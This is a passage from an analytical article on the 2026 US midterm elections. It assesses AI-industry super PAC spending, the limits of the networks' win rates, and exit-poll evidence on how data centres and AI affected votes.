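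Carson said Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". That is possible, but Graham was already in trouble when Building the Future got involved, so her bad prospects may have prompted its spending rather than resulted from it. Andrews also campaigned on children's online safety and phone-free schools. Republicans with far more help also lost in Texas, where Musk spent about $224 million on them and Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

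Leading the Future also backed Sen. Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Mississippi Republican, whose race was too close to call in the first days after the election. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, a later analysis of CNN's voter poll, lists Mississippi among the states where Democratic Senate candidates won.

In Montana's 1st District, American Mission spent $590,428 supporting Republican Aaron Flint, and Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him. Flint lost. In California, Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Rep. Jimmy Gomez and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Both results are consistent with Guardrails Alliance's claim that its message works with voters, but two races are too few to test it.

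Two others who wrote state AI laws did better than Bores. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco with support from a committee to which Public First had transferred $3 million. Manny Rutinel won in Colorado's 8th District after making his work on AI laws central to his campaign. These wins show that writing an AI law does not end a political career, and both men can now write federal bills. They are weak evidence that the laws won votes, since San Francisco reliably elects Democrats and a strong national swing helped Democrats in places like Rutinel's district.

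### What the win rates leave out

When NDTV Profit counted, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported had won (85%), with two races undecided. Public First supported 17 candidates, and 10 won (59%). But Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway.

The number of seats a network gained is its actual wins minus the wins its candidates would have had without its money. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who each have a 97.5% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. Without any help, they would win on average

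40 × 0.975 + 8 × 0.25 = 41 seats.

A network could therefore match Leading the Future's record with advertisements that had no effect. A real effect would also be hard to detect. If the advertisements raised the chances of the eight weaker candidates from 25% to 35%, the average number of wins would rise by only 0.8, to 41.8. The standard deviation from chance alone is √(40 × 0.975 × 0.025 + 8 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 1.6 wins, twice the size of that gain.

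The success rate also depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. Molly White, who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, looked at primary spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs and donors in 88 seats. In White's *Election results*, the spenders got the outcome they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%. But only 72% of the money was spent on the winning side, because they lost some of the most expensive races.

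A network's win-loss record also depends on the party mix of its candidates. Most Republicans whom either side's super PACs supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune count that Stan cites. The same candidates and advertisements would have produced a better record in a year when Republicans did well.

Leading the Future's win rate covers only the 48 candidates it supported, so it leaves out the network's best-known success, against Bores. The network's wider purpose may have been to frighten other politicians. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the network wanted to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out". Suppose 30 members of Congress would have sponsored a strict AI bill, but ten decided against it after watching the Bores race. The network would have changed ten members' decisions without spending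 anything in their districts, and its win rate would be the same.

A threat like this can work even if the advertisements did not cause Bores' defeat, as long as other politicians think they did. The threat also depends more on the $140 million the network announced than on the money it held. But politicians also saw Public First spend even more to defend Bores, and about half of House Democrats still backed the September request for a vote on AI safeguards, though more might have done so without the threat. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing how many AI bills members sponsored before and after June, using retiring members as a comparison group.

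Winning candidates also may not vote as their supporters hope. Donalds supported state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". The network's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, did not mention AI directly, so voters who liked it did not necessarily endorse a position on AI. The money may still buy meetings, but lawmakers' votes in 2027 will be better evidence of influence than the election results.

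### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. These add up to the widely quoted 56%. The Daily Caller News Foundation says the question was about "AI and data centers", but CBS News, which reported a similar result in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), mentions only data centres. CBS's description is probably the accurate one. If so, a voter angry about water use could have called the issue crucial without having any opinion on AI systems.

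Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described data centres as a "top issue" for a majority of voters. That overstates the result, because voters could call several issues major factors without ranking them. CBS News adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. In CNN's poll, 62% of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate called government corruption crucial, and 59% called the cost of living crucial. At most 46% of them could have said the same of data centres, even if Democrats had received only half of the vote and every voter who called data centres crucial had voted Democratic.

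Asking people to choose a single top issue would normally measure salience better. NBC did so, and *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, gives the full results.

| Most important issue facing the country | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Economy | 39% |
| State of democracy | 33% |
| Immigration | 14% |
| Health care | 8% |
| Foreign policy | 4% |
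| Crime | 3% |

AI was not among the six options, so the table doesn't show where it would have ranked. Polls before the election suggested that voters were wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the issues that decided their votes, according to HR NEWS.

NBC also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. This is higher than Quinnipiac's September figure, but Quinnipiac surveyed all adults and asked about their day-to-day lives, so the gap is not evidence that opinion worsened in October. A negative view of AI also does not show that the issue affected anyone's vote.

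Similar figures from several broadcasters may come from the same survey, rather than confirming each other. In 2025 the research company SSRS ran one survey of voters for six news organisations, including CBS, CNN and NBC (CBS News, 2025). SSRS also conducted CNN's 2026 poll, which gave voters the same six choices for top issue as NBC's. If the broadcasters shared a survey again, a flaw in one question would affect all of their reports.

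### Data centres, superintelligence and the swing to the Democrats

People oppose data centres mostly for local reasons. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres in their communities, and 65% were opposed. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, according to the researchers' article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026). If these are shares of all respondents, distrust of AI or the industry accounts for about a fifth of the opponents. Fear of superintelligence can be only part of that fifth, though one respondent did want AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a large scale.

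CBS News found that voters' views of data centres were related to their views of AI. Data centres may be the only part of the AI industry that people can see and vote on. But a legislator who blocks one in her district has done what most data centre opponents want, and companies can still train the same model somewhere else.

Ballot measures are the clearest evidence of opinion on data centres because they do not involve a choice between parties. Voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 cases, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban on construction in Ohio. The count is slightly too high because it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. The measures also offered only a yes-or-no choice, and the AI Policy Institute's June poll suggests that fewer people would keep data centres out if the alternative were to allow them with safety rules.

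It is much harder to tell whether data centres helped Democrats win. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic traits. This seems to be the only academic analysis so far, and it cannot show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first. Some people may have turned against data centres because the Democrats they already preferred were attacking them. Anger about prices could also lead people both to oppose a data centre and to vote against the party in power.

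Most Republican voters told exit pollsters that they opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. In Texas, Gov. Greg Abbott and the Senate candidate Ken Paxton both turned against data centres as opposition grew, but lost. Voters may not have believed the two candidates, or may have voted against them for other reasons.

Voters were also weighing issues other than AI. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that voters frustrated with the economy had turned against his party. In NBC's poll, 63% of voters disapproved of Trump, and 44% said opposing him was one reason for their House vote. Three-quarters rated the economy as either not so good or poor, and 70% of that group voted Democratic. A swing caused by these factors would have helped Democratic candidates whatever they said about AI.

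New Jersey's 2nd District is probably the best evidence that data centres affected a result. Rep. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican who had won by 17 points in 2024, supported a large data centre in the district and later backed away from it. He lost by three points to Zack Mullock, who had attacked him over it. The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* also reports that local Democrats swept the races in the county where the data centre stands.

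Van Drew's margin fell by 20 points, but much of that could be due to the national swing. If similar districts without a disputed data centre moved by 17 points on average, the project would explain about three points at most, just enough to decide this race. Researchers could make that comparison across the country once they have matched proposed data centres to districts. They would have to account for companies building where land and power are cheap, because those places may have been moving politically for other reasons.

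NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, an advocacy group, commissioned the poll. A lead on an issue does not necessarily win a party votes, and Democrats probably led on many issues in a year this good for them.

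### What the winners have promised

The firmest commitments since the election are about data centres, which governors can act on without waiting for Congress. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in Texas, has vowed to stop data centre construction. Democrats whose platforms included tough positions on data centres also took the governorships of Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

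Members of Congress have mostly promised oversight and standards. Rep. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, said she would regulate chatbots and demand federal standards for generative AI. Public First had spent over $1.6 million to help her win her primary. Sen. Ed Markey promised to send many subpoenas to the chief executives of AI companies. Rep. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who had received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation".

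Superintelligence came up mainly in speeches. Sen. Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won decisively, spoke of technology executives who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. Casar, the House sponsor of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, said the new majority must make it a top priority to protect people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". No newly elected member appears to have promised, after winning, to vote for the ban.

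Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 elections, and Guardrails Alliance plans to oppose the candidates the industry supports. Carson expects that by then politicians of both parties will have to take a critical position on technology. His network will be trying to bring that about, so candidates becoming more critical would not by itself show that voters had demanded it.
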